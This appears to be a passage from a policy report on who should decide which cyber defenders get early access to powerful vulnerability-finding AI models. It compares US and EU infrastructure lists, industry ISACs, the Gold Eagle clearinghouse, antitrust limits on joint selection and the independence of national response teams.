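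In 2013, President Obama created a separate list for cyberattacks. Section 9 of Executive Order 13636 required Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Officials told the owners in confidence that they were on the list, explained the basis for the decision, and let them ask for reconsideration. In recommendations that CISA (2023) published, the agency's own advisers stressed the shortcomings of this process and said that newer work on "systemically important entities" should replace it.

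President Biden replaced it with the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), which directed CISA to identify organisations whose disruption could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts". CISA draws on suggestions from the agencies responsible for each sector and on its own study of how failures spread between sectors. Officials reportedly expected the list to name fewer than 500 organisations. The list also satisfies the Section 9 requirement, so a second list is unnecessary.

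Under the memorandum, the list should guide which organisations get federal information and other help first, so it is the closest thing the United States has to an existing order of priority for early access. But it lacks the democratic backing that makes lists set by law attractive. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have put a similar designation into statute. Industry groups opposed it, and the final defence bill left it out.

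It is also unclear how much of the memorandum is still in use. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all critical-infrastructure policy, with recommendations due in 180 days. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether officials had delivered them. The memorandum seems to remain in force, but outsiders can't tell whether CISA still updates the list.

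### Europe's public rule and Australia's private declarations

The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, comes closest to what supporters of legal lists want. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed it, and anyone can read which organisations it covers. It applies to 18 sectors, divided into "sectors of high criticality", such as energy, health and drinking water, and "other critical sectors", such as food and postal services. In these sectors it generally covers organisations with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million.

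Large organisations in the highly critical sectors are "essential entities", and regulators can inspect them without evidence of a breach. Most of the others are "important entities", which regulators usually investigate only when they have such evidence. One common estimate is that the two groups total about 160,000 organisations. National authorities keep the registers, but a company can work out its own status from the text of the law. Governments can also add a smaller operator if its failure could significantly affect public safety or health.

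Australia combines a public statute with a secret list. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act defines classes of critical asset across 11 sectors. The home affairs minister can privately declare some of these assets "systems of national significance", after considering what their failure would do to the economy, defence and other critical assets. The minister must consult the operator first, and the operator can later ask for a review. By mid-2023 there were about 170 such systems.

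Defenders can't always see a list that a statute authorises. Australia's declarations and the 2007 American list are both secret, although Parliament authorised the first and Congress the second. The 16 American sectors are public, but presidents chose them. A refused applicant needs a rule that legislators approved and that the applicant can read, and of these regimes only NIS2 offers much of both.

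### Five applicants

Suppose five defenders apply for early access, and each has an identical counterpart in Europe. The first is a regional hospital with 120 beds and 400 staff. The second is a cloud provider that employs thousands of people and stores data for banks and government departments. The third is a water utility with 14 employees that serves a town of 9,000. The fourth is a volunteer who maintains a free code library that thousands of products use to open image files. The fifth is an independent researcher who looks for flaws in medical devices without a contract from their makers.

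| Applicant | In one of the 16 US sectors? | On the US list of systemically important entities? | Status under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional hospital | Yes | Very unlikely | Essential |
| Cloud provider | Yes | Probably | Essential |
| Water utility | Yes | Very unlikely | Outside, unless its government adds it |
| Library maintainer | Arguably | Very unlikely | Outside |
| Independent researcher | No | No | Outside |

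Whether the hospital qualifies depends on which American list a legislature picks. It belongs to the health care sector, but its closure would not debilitate the country or cause failures elsewhere. It easily qualifies under NIS2, where only sector and size matter. The cloud provider is a strong candidate under every list because so many other organisations would fail with it.

The water utility is too small to be covered by NIS2, although its customers need water as much as a larger utility's do. Its government could still include it on public health grounds, but then someone would again be deciding on individual defenders.

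The library maintainer may protect more people than the other four combined. The maintainer arguably works in information technology, but the memorandum covers organisations that own, operate or control critical infrastructure, which hardly describes a volunteer. The researcher would also be left out. NIS2 has a research sector, but it covers organisations that do applied research for commercial use, and one person would be too small in any case.

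A draft American rule would be broader. In 2022 Congress told CISA to require critical-infrastructure organisations to report serious cyber incidents. The version CISA proposed in April 2024 covers companies above a certain size in any of the 16 sectors, plus smaller ones that meet published criteria. Hospitals with at least 100 beds qualify, as do water systems serving more than 3,300 people, so both of the small operators would be covered. Another criterion covers whoever develops and maintains certain kinds of software with special privileges or a critical role in security. On a literal reading, that might include a volunteer's encryption library, though perhaps not an image library. The researcher would still not qualify.

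### Operators on the list, flaws in the software

The most serious fault of these lists, as the maintainer's case shows, is that they mostly name organisations that run services, whereas many of the flaws an AI model finds are in software those organisations buy or download. The hospital can't repair the image library itself. Obama's order even forbade officials to put commercial IT products on the Section 9 list. A developer that followed such a list would miss some of the keystone defenders, whose work protects everyone downstream.

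A legislature could answer this by extending eligibility to the suppliers of listed operators. It could start from CISA's 55 "national critical functions", which describe services society needs, such as medical care, rather than the organizations that provide them. Officials could take a function, find the operators that perform it, and trace the software those operators share, which would eventually lead to the image library.

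But a hospital depends on thousands of pieces of software, so someone would have to decide how far down the supply chain to go. CISA doesn't seem close to making that decision for AI access. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, reports that in its October plan the agency promises guidance on dependence on third parties but mentions AI only briefly.

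### The smallest operators

Putting a small operator on a list achieves little if the operator can't use the model. Probably none of the water utility's 14 employees could tell a dangerous flaw from a false alarm, and testing a fix on a working pump could cut off the town's water.

Supporters of legal categories can point out that Executive Order 14409 explicitly mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that small banks were pleased, but its headline overstates what the order does. The order tells CISA only to help small operators get the models "where appropriate", and CISA's binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies, so they can't force a developer to serve a bank. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*,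 read the clause as meaning that the models "may also be made available" to such operators.

Still, the clause in the order identifies operators whose customers would suffer badly from a failure even if the rest of the country barely noticed. The lists of the most important organisations can't do this, because they are based on failures that would disrupt the whole country and so almost inevitably favour the cloud provider. The order includes no rule for choosing between the two groups when there isn't room for both.

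Some practical help has followed. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Project Lifeline 250, which will give hospitals in South Carolina free cybersecurity help with support from industry. *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (StateScoop, 2026) reports that a nonprofit is working with OpenAI to help state and local governments. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project, plans to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. It is looking for charitable grants, but its founder says the federal government will ultimately have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

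These schemes answer the objection better than a place on a list would, because they supply people as well as tools. However, they are small and scattered, so a rural hospital over the border in Georgia gets nothing from a programme for South Carolina. The states are poorly placed to fill the gaps. Their technology and security chiefs say they need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and health care, according to *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026).

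### Fair to everyone, or safe to share?

CISA estimated that its draft reporting rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. By June, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations. If each organisation covered by the rule set up three accounts, nearly a million people could use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public, and a thief would need to steal only one account to use it too. A list of 500 organisations would be much easier to police, but it would leave out almost every hospital and water company in the country.

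Size thresholds don't solve the problem. CISA defended the thresholds in its draft by arguing that attackers are more likely to target larger organisations and that attacks on them do more damage. That is a sensible reason to ask large companies for reports, but a weaker one for denying a small utility the means to defend itself, especially if capable AI models make small targets easier to attack.

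The best reply is to separate eligibility from access. The law could determine which organisations matter enough to be considered, and the developer could check only whether they can keep the model secure. A listed hospital would still need protected accounts and trained staff, and it might start with a more restricted version. The developer would keep some discretion, but much less than it has now, and an outside reviewer could check whether the hospital's accounts met a published security standard.

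Even so, the law would produce a very long list of defenders without ranking them. The classified 2007 list does rank assets by the damage their loss would cause, but CISA and other users told government auditors that the results were of little use.

### Lobbying for a place

Companies lobby over critical-infrastructure lists too, and they would lobby harder if a place on one brought early access to the best models. When Homeland Security asked the states to nominate assets for a national database, it grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. Homeland Security used the database to help share out antiterrorism grants, which gave states a reason to nominate more assets. The instructions were also vague, so San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset while New York entered its subway stations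 separately.

People can also use a list for a purpose it was never meant to serve. In March 2020 CISA published advice on which workers were essential during the pandemic. Some business leaders cited it as authority to keep their workplaces open, although CISA said it was only advisory. Labour groups and local officials sometimes disputed these claims. Some states wrote the advice into their own rules, which gave it legal force there. If a developer or an agency used an old infrastructure list to decide who gets early access to AI, it could claim the authority of a legislature that had never considered AI access.

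New industries are already seeking designation as critical infrastructure. Space companies have campaigned for their own sector, and members of Congress introduced bills to create it in two successive Congresses. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covers a report that recommends a sector for AI, with CISA as the lead agency. Designation would give the industry federal services and tools. If it also brought early access, AI companies would qualify for priority use of one another's models.

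However, companies often lobby to stay off these lists because designation usually brings duties. Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA risk management center plans to work with private sector partners* (2024) notes that several industry groups were scrutinising the work on systemically important entities. CISA's draft incident-reporting rule also met strong resistance, partly over the number of companies it would cover, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. In February 2026 the government announced more public meetings on the rule.

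That reluctance could be useful. If early access required organisations to accept inspections and report their security failures, a petting zoo would have little reason to apply. NIS2 already imposes such duties on the organisations it covers, and essential entities can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the same duties would be hardest on the 14-person water utility, which might decide that it could not afford the inspections or the risk of a fine.

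## The case for industry bodies and a shared clearinghouse

Even if a law made 300,000 organisations eligible for early access, someone would still have to decide which of them go first. Defenders could make that decision themselves. Banks would agree on which banks and suppliers most needed a new model, hospitals would do the same, and AI developers would work from their lists.

Suppose 400 small banks all pay the same company to run their customers' accounts. An AI developer would see 400 minor applicants, and a government list of important operators might omit the company. The banks know they rely on it and would probably put it first on their own list for early access. That list could correct the main fault of critical-infrastructure lists, which mostly name operators and miss the suppliers they depend on.

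Joint control also makes it harder for one person or company to keep a defender out over a grudge or rivalry. A developer can quietly refuse a competitor, and a White House official can leave out a critic. On a committee of 15 banks, a member who wanted to exclude a competitor or critic would have to persuade the others, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter. This protection fails if all 15 want the same firm kept out.

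A committee of banks also has little reason to put a water company ahead of its own members. Someone else would have to decide how many early-access places each sector got, and that decision may be the most contested part of the ranking.

### How the banks' ISAC works

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) grew out of a 1998 presidential directive. Its *Operating Rules* limit full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations, so regulators have already done much of the vetting. Companies that sell security products or run other firms' security join in separate categories.

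Regulators may not use FS-ISAC's member channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own systems. Central banks and supervisors have a separate forum, and FS-ISAC says that subscribing to it does not make them members.

Technology companies have no comparable regulator, so their ISAC, IT-ISAC, has to judge applicants itself. Applicants fill in a form, answer IT-ISAC's questions and must meet criteria that it can amend. IT-ISAC then has "sole discretion" to decide whether they qualify. Anthropic and Mozilla use much the same phrase about their own decisions.

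FS-ISAC's members sign binding agreements and follow the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how far a recipient may share a warning. A member that leaked a red-labelled message would break its agreement and could expect to lose access. Membership can also end over unpaid dues. Under Health-ISAC's *Membership Terms and Conditions*, for example, membership lasts 12 months and renews only if the member pays. Removing members for leaks or unpaid dues is little preparation for deciding whether a member has misused a model that can write exploits, especially as the evidence would be in the developer's records.

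FS-ISAC sets each firm's annual dues by the firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges from measures such as assets and revenue. The members elect the board, according to CybersecTools' online directory entry *FS-ISAC*, and the directors are security executives from major financial institutions. FS-ISAC needs the board's approval to change its rules.

Another directory, Brandfetch, lists FS-ISAC as having more than 5,000 members in over 70 countries. The United States alone had about 4,400 insured banks and a similar number of federally insured credit unions in mid-2025. Even if all 5,000 members were American banks and credit unions, about two in five of those institutions would be outside FS-ISAC. The actual share outside must be larger, because many members are foreign, or are insurers and investment firms.

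Membership is much lower in some other sectors. In 2023, supporters of a bill to subsidise membership of the water industry's ISAC said that only about 400 of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems belonged to it. A committee elected by fewer than 1% of water systems would know little about most of the others.

### From the AI-ISAC to Gold Eagle

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI to share intelligence on AI security threats across critical-infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the national cyber director. The plan gave it no say over who could use which model. It would also have been an unusual ISAC, because a government department would have run it instead of its members.

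Homeland Security does not appear to have opened the AI-ISAC. The June 2026 executive order does not mention it, and neither does the announcement of the clearinghouse that the order created.

The White House (2026) announced the launch of the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The order made the Treasury responsible for forming it, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA.

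The White House credited open-source partners and critical-infrastructure companies with building the system but did not name them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described Anthropic as an expected participant. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's briefing published two weeks after the launch, said the administration had still not explained how a company could join or how officials would set priorities.

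The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to handle the duplicate reports and false alarms that early access has made more common. If three banks run a powerful model on the same payment software, they may all find the same flaw and send the software's maker three reports, along with a dozen false alarms. Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the duplicates, check that the flaw is real and judge how urgent it is. It passes selected reports to the response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates disclosure with the software makers. Operators then learn which patches to install first. Gold Eagle is also supposed to keep participants from scanning the same code.

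Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that checking and merging reports would have real value if the government did it well. She was doubtful about coordinating the scanning, which "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like.

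Moussouris and other experts also questioned the choice of the Treasury. The department has some connection to the work because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But Moussouris pointed out that software makers and researchers have trusted the Carnegie Mellon team for decades and already work with CISA. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, thought the government had no need to step in. IBM and Red Hat had already set up a coordination project called Lightwell, and the security company Chainguard had set up another called Athena. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, hoped all these projects would work together and predicted "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

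### Does Gold Eagle decide who gets the models?

On paper, the clearinghouse doesn't select the trusted partners. Under the text in the Federal Register, it coordinates scans, finds and checks flaws, and organises patches. A different section covers the selection of trusted partners, with its own deadline and a different group of officials. K&L Gates also treats the two as separate.

The contrary evidence is an unnamed source's claim, reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, that the White House would control access through Gold Eagle. The article also said that the future of Project Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still taking applications in the autumn, and the national cyber director's office sent its first message clearing partners on 25 June, almost three weeks before Gold Eagle's launch. The source may have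 been right that the White House was taking control of access but wrong that it would do so through Gold Eagle.

Whoever runs the Gold Eagle clearinghouse can influence which operators first hear about a serious flaw, which resembles choosing who gets early access to a model. A week's warning may be worth more to a small utility than a model it can't operate. Gold Eagle's legal authority for this is modest. The White House said it uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", and Congress has not passed a law creating it. Companies take part voluntarily, and the clearinghouse cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

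The order therefore created a shared body for handling flaws but left developers and officials to choose the early users. If an industry body were to choose them, it would have to be a new organization or an existing ISAC taking on work that no ISAC was designed to do.

### What the companies asked for in August

On 27 August more than 100 companies and organisations published an open letter calling for a surge in AI-powered cyber defence. Otto lists Anthropic, Google, Amazon Web Services, Capital One, Mastercard and Visa among the signatories. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later reported that more than 150 others had joined OpenAI in signing.

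*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter hosted by OpenAI, is fairly specific about who should have access. It asks governments to expand trusted access programmes faster, especially for critical-infrastructure supply chains. It calls for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get capable defensive AI, permission to test their systems, and practical help. It also asks AI companies to provide "responsible model access", funding and training, above all to critical-infrastructure defenders with few resources.

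It also suggests that defenders should use cheaper models for most work and save the strongest ones for the hardest problems. If that is good advice, fewer organisations need early access than the eligibility lists include.

The letter does not propose who should choose which defenders get early access. It says that "no single company should control the future", but asks for larger trusted access programmes without asking developers to share control of them. Hospitals and utilities would get help "through trusted security providers and partners", so small defenders could end up reaching the models through signatories such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. That may be sensible, since a rural hospital needs people as well as software, but it would also give the security companies a good deal of influence over which hospitals were helped first.

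### When competitors sit on the committee

If a start-up selling threat detection applied for early access to a new model, and two of the largest security companies sat on the committee that decides, those companies might have good reasons to refuse the start-up, but they would also gain from refusing it.

American antitrust law is stricter about companies jointly refusing to do business with someone than about one company refusing alone. A business acting alone can generally choose its customers, but an agreement among competitors to cut off a rival, called a group boycott, can violate the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically, and in other cases they weigh the harm to competition against any benefits.

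*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) concerned a body much like an ISAC. The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news only with one another. An applicant that competed with a member could join only if that member agreed, or if the applicant paid a large fee and won a vote of the whole membership. The Supreme Court held that these rules broke the law. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with a current member.

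In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members disconnect their private lines to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange because it had given him no notice or hearing. In 1985, the Court declined to automatically condemn a stationery cooperative for expelling a member without a hearing. It held that courts must look at the actual effects of an expulsion unless the group has market power or controls something businesses need to compete. Early access to the strongest cyber model could well be something businesses need to compete.

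These cases allow an industry committee that publishes its criteria, keeps an applicant's competitors out of the vote and hears the applicant before refusing. They also give joint selection an unexpected advantage, because a security company can sue if its competitors jointly shut it out, but has almost nowhere to complain if a developer turns it down or the White House leaves it off its list. The case might take years, by which time early access would be worthless, but the threat of a lawsuit should still make a committee careful. A rejected hospital would benefit less, because it would struggle to show that its exclusion had harmed competition.

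ISACs already have some antitrust protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies that work together on cybersecurity, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). But it expressly excludes boycotts and the exchange of customer lists. Banks can safely tell one another about a flaw, but the act would not protect them if they agreed to deny a competitor access to a model.

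The risk of a lawsuit is real for AI developers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The case doesn't concern early access, and similar public remarks are weak evidence of a deal. But developers thinking of choosing defenders together will have noticed the suit.

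Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems right for selecting defenders too, because an exemption would remove the main legal check on a committee of competitors. Regulators could instead use guidance to tell the committee in advance which criteria and procedures are legally safe.

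### Who can afford a seat

Charging by size means small firms pay less, but the firms that pay most also tend to have the most influence. FS-ISAC's monthly meeting of security chiefs is open only to certain membership tiers, apparently the higher ones. American community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical notifications. Most American banks are below that size. If FS-ISAC ranked applicants for early access, many of the banks with no security staff would take little part in the discussion.

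Briefing banks without going through a formal body can be worse. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five very large banks about the model. The head of JPMorganChase, which is a Glasswing partner, was invited but could not attend. Ovais Rehman Shah points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Shah wants regulators to set out when they will call such meetings, who must attend, and what summary they will get. An ISAC could at least have passed a warning to thousands of members the same day.

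Trade associations, which FS-ISAC admits as members, can also represent small firms. An association of community banks could nominate the supplier that most of them share, and no individual bank would need to pay for a seat. For this to work, the association needs somebody who understands the technology, and the larger members need to listen.

Public money is a more direct answer, but an unreliable one. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, had more than 18,000 members when CISA helped pay for it and membership was free. CISA ended its funding in September 2025, and the ISAC began charging for membership. A selecting body that relied on a similar grant could lose its smallest members if the grant ended and it had to charge them.

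### When the government hosts the body

The Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, also supervises national banks through one of its bureaus. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, relays a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, adding that companies might be especially reluctant to report flaws that had no fix yet.

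Applying for early access could require even more awkward admissions. To show that it needs help, a hospital might have to reveal that nobody reads its security alerts at night or that its scanners run on obsolete software. It would be reluctant to put this in writing if its regulator could read the application.

Companies also worry about the government's own security. Finextra's *Industry associations highlight cybersecurity risks at US regulatory agencies* reports that in 2025 four financial industry groups told Bessent that regulators were "equally a target of malicious actors". Moussouris made the same objection to Gold Eagle, since a central store of unpatched flaws would save hackers from having to break into each software maker separately. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also notes this danger. A private body holding the same data would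 be an attractive target too.

Those who favor giving the government this role can cite the 2015 act, which offers protection from lawsuits and public-records requests and limits how regulators can use what companies share. But the protections apply only if a company meets the act's conditions, and K&L Gates warns against assuming that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the government.

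The act has also become unreliable. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods, with more gaps in between. During one lapse, an American Banker opinion piece, *Cybersecurity protections have lapsed due to congressional inaction*, predicted a "general chilling effect" on sharing. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

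FS-ISAC's arrangement suggests a way around the problem that doesn't depend on Congress. FS-ISAC keeps supervisors out of its members' channels and gives them a separate forum. A body selecting defenders could similarly take applications in confidence and send the government only the applicants' names, so that it could check for hostile applicants. Officials would then know who was applying without learning where each applicant was weak. Since they would see the name of everyone the body proposed to admit, the body would need to insist that they give a reason, at least in confidence, whenever they rejected someone.

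## The case for computer emergency response teams, and their independence

A committee of banks can rank banks, but it has no good way to decide whether a bank should come before a hospital. A national computer emergency response team (CERT) helps both when they are attacked, and it doesn't sell AI models or compete with the applicants. CERTs also make a similar choice already when they decide whom to warn about a software flaw. Suppose a researcher tells a CERT about a flaw in a free code library that 40 companies build into their products. If the CERT alerts all 40, one of them may leak the news before a fix is ready. If it alerts only the ten largest, customers of the other 30 are in danger as soon as those ten publish their patches. Whoever gives out early access to a model must likewise weigh reaching more defenders against the risk of a dangerous model spreading.

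When a CERT decides whom to warn about a flaw in a software library, it can look up which products contain the library, and that largely determines who needs to know. Deciding whether a water company should get an AI model before a browser maker is harder, because no such fact determines the answer. The teams' experience is most useful for choosing among vendors and maintainers, who can fix the flaws they find.

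The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, the oldest team, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it is reported, even if the maker has no patch. The rule is public, and it stops a slow company from keeping a flaw quiet for years. The center's record on early access is weaker. In 2001 it helped found the Internet Security Alliance, whose members paid to get warnings before the public did. Two years later, someone calling himself "Hack4life" posted several of the center's unreleased warnings on a public mailing list.

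### How response teams learn to trust one another

Germany's national team helped to uncover the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar. According to *Global Incident Response* (Droz, 2022), the team noticed an Iranian user's question about Gmail and passed it to its Dutch counterpart, with which it had no formal contract. The Dutch government later asked Microsoft to delay a security update in the Netherlands for a week because it would have broken government websites that still used DigiNotar's certificates. Microsoft agreed, and Droz thinks the talks would have taken weeks if the company had called in lawyers first.

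Droz, who has long been active in the teams' global forum, calls this "network governance", in which independent organisations work together for years towards a shared goal with no one in charge. He cites Elinor Ostrom, who won the economics Nobel in 2009 and found that communities could manage scarce water well in this way. But thousands of strangers applying for access to an AI model are not much like the communities in Ostrom's best-known cases, which were fairly small and whose members could watch one another.

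The forum, called FIRST, dates from 1990 and tries to help teams that haven't met trust each other. A candidate team must find two member teams to sponsor it, and the main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation (FIRST, 2023). The candidate scores itself against a standard model of how a response team should work, and must reach a set level on 11 measures, including a clear mandate and a defined group of people to serve. The main sponsor then visits, in person or by video, to judge whether the team would be useful and could be trusted. The visit should also establish that the team will protect the information it receives (FIRST, 2020). Carnegie Mellon's team and Cisco wrote the original rules for these visits.

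After that, a committee reviews the application, all member teams can object, and the board votes. FIRST estimates the whole process takes seven months. If someone objects, the candidate and its sponsors hear about the problem and can try to fix it. A rejected team can reapply once it shows that its situation has changed. Candidates therefore learn more about a refusal than applicants to Anthropic's or OpenAI's programmes do.

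Europe has a parallel system with three levels, described in TF-CSIRT's *Trusted Introducer*. A "listed" team has been endorsed by its peers, an "accredited" team has also committed to defined good practice, and a "certified" team has passed an audit. Trusted Introducer's *Invitation Package for TI “Listed” Status* (2022) requires at least two recognised teams or individuals to support a listing. Listed teams can attend TF-CSIRT's open meetings, but only accredited and certified teams can attend its closed sessions. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, counted only 47 certified teams in a community of more than 500.

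The levels would suit AI access quite well, since a defender could start with a restricted model and earn access to a stronger one. Sponsorship would work badly because it favors teams that already know people, and staff at a rural hospital probably know nobody at a national CERT. Droz has seen the same problem between continents. Teams in Africa told him that large Western technology companies never answered their requests, while people at those companies told him the requests made no sense. The two sides were using words such as "phishing" to mean different things.

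FIRST is also more exposed to commercial interests than a national team. Its members include corporate teams at Google, Airbus and Samsung, according to SecurityBrief UK. In 2019, FIRST's board included people from Cisco, Siemens and Juniper Networks. If a start-up applied for early access through FIRST, a competitor might have the right to object.

### Where governments put their national teams

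The national team is the likeliest candidate to select defenders within a country, and governments disagree about where it belongs.

| National team | Where it sits | What the placement gives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's NCSC, Canada's Cyber Centre, Australia's ACSC | Inside the agency that intercepts foreign communications | Secret threat information and expert staff | Trust among foreigners, who may fear that it will use their flaws |
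| Germany's BSI | Under the interior ministry | Legal powers and a close link to government networks | Distance from police and domestic intelligence |
| Netherlands' NCSC | Under the justice ministry | A close link to police and crisis planners | Confidence that a call for help won't become a criminal case |
| India's CERT-In | Under the electronics and IT ministry | Knowledge of the technology industry | Distance from a ministry that both promotes and regulates that industry |
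| United States' CISA | A civilian agency in Homeland Security | No spying mission | First-hand secret intelligence, which it needs other agencies to supply |

Germany's interior ministry oversees both the BSI and ZITiS, an office that develops surveillance and hacking tools for the police, although the German arrangement looks more civilian than the British one. The ministry's influence also showed in 2022, when BSI officials consulted it before warning the public against Kaspersky. If the BSI chose who got early access to a model, a rejected company might well ask whether the agency had consulted the ministry about that decision too.

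In the Netherlands, where the response team answers to the justice ministry, the tension is with law enforcement. Droz points out that responders want to stop an attack while police want to arrest someone, and these aims can conflict. A company might want its server switched off, while a detective might prefer to leave it running and watch the intruder. An applicant for early access might also hesitate to tell such a team about an old, unreported breach.

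India's team, CERT-In, has broad powers but little transparency. In 2022 it ordered organisations to report many kinds of incident within six hours, and virtual private network providers to keep customer records for five years. Several of these providers removed their servers from India. The following year the government exempted CERT-In from India's freedom of information law, so a hospital that was denied early access would struggle to find out why.

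CISA has the cleanest mission of the seven but little protection from its own government. DiMolfetta reported that CISA lacked clear guidance from the White House even after it got Mythos Preview.

### From reported flaw to weapon

Every team that coordinates repairs of security flaws holds secrets that a spy would want. A researcher may report a flaw in a common office router, and the maker may need two months to fix it. In that time, an intelligence service that learned of the flaw could use it to enter any network with that router. If the team also chose which defenders got early access to advanced AI, it would know which companies had no access to a strong model and were therefore least likely to find an intruder.

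In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), experts from 20 states, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States, agreed on a voluntary norm that a state should not attack another state's authorised response teams or use its own for "malicious international activity". In 2021 a second United Nations group added that states should avoid politicising the teams and respect "the independent character of their functions". It also suggested that governments publicly declare they won't misuse the teams.

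The norm does not settle the router case. A team that only passes a flaw to its government's spy agency has not attacked anyone, and that government may not regard spying as malicious. Droz doubts that states would ever agree to give up espionage. A better norm here would forbid teams to share an unfixed flaw with anyone who might exploit it, but no group of governments has agreed to that.

China has gone in the opposite direction. Under a rule that took effect in September 2021, companies that supply network products must report a flaw to the industry ministry's platform within two days of finding it, according to the law firm Garrigues. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still treats the deadline as current law. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* says the rule also prohibits disclosure to foreign entities, although the rule's text makes an exception for the product's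 maker.

Few companies can fix a flaw in two days, so the state usually learns of it while attackers can still exploit it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, exploits flaws submitted to the government. The commission advises Congress and tends to take a hard line on China, but an Atlantic Council study described by Temple-Raston (2024) similarly found that information about the flaws reaches state-sponsored hackers. The study traced one route through China's national response team, which shared reports with partners including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

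Alibaba's experience suggests how Chinese officials see the duty. In late 2021 one of its engineers found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging program used worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it. According to Droz, the government objected that Alibaba should have told it first. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company's cloud business for six months.

The rule complicates selection in other countries too. If an American developer gives early access to a network equipment maker that also sells in China, and the maker finds a flaw in its own product, it may have to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry within two days. Whoever selects the defenders would want to ask about this before admitting the company.

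The EU has a milder reporting law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Under duties that were due to begin in September 2026, manufacturers have 24 hours to tell a national response team and ENISA about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that governments could misuse a list of unfixed flaws. The danger is smaller than in China because the duty covers only flaws that some attacker already has, but other attackers could still use the list if they obtained it.

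### Does placement change how a team behaves?

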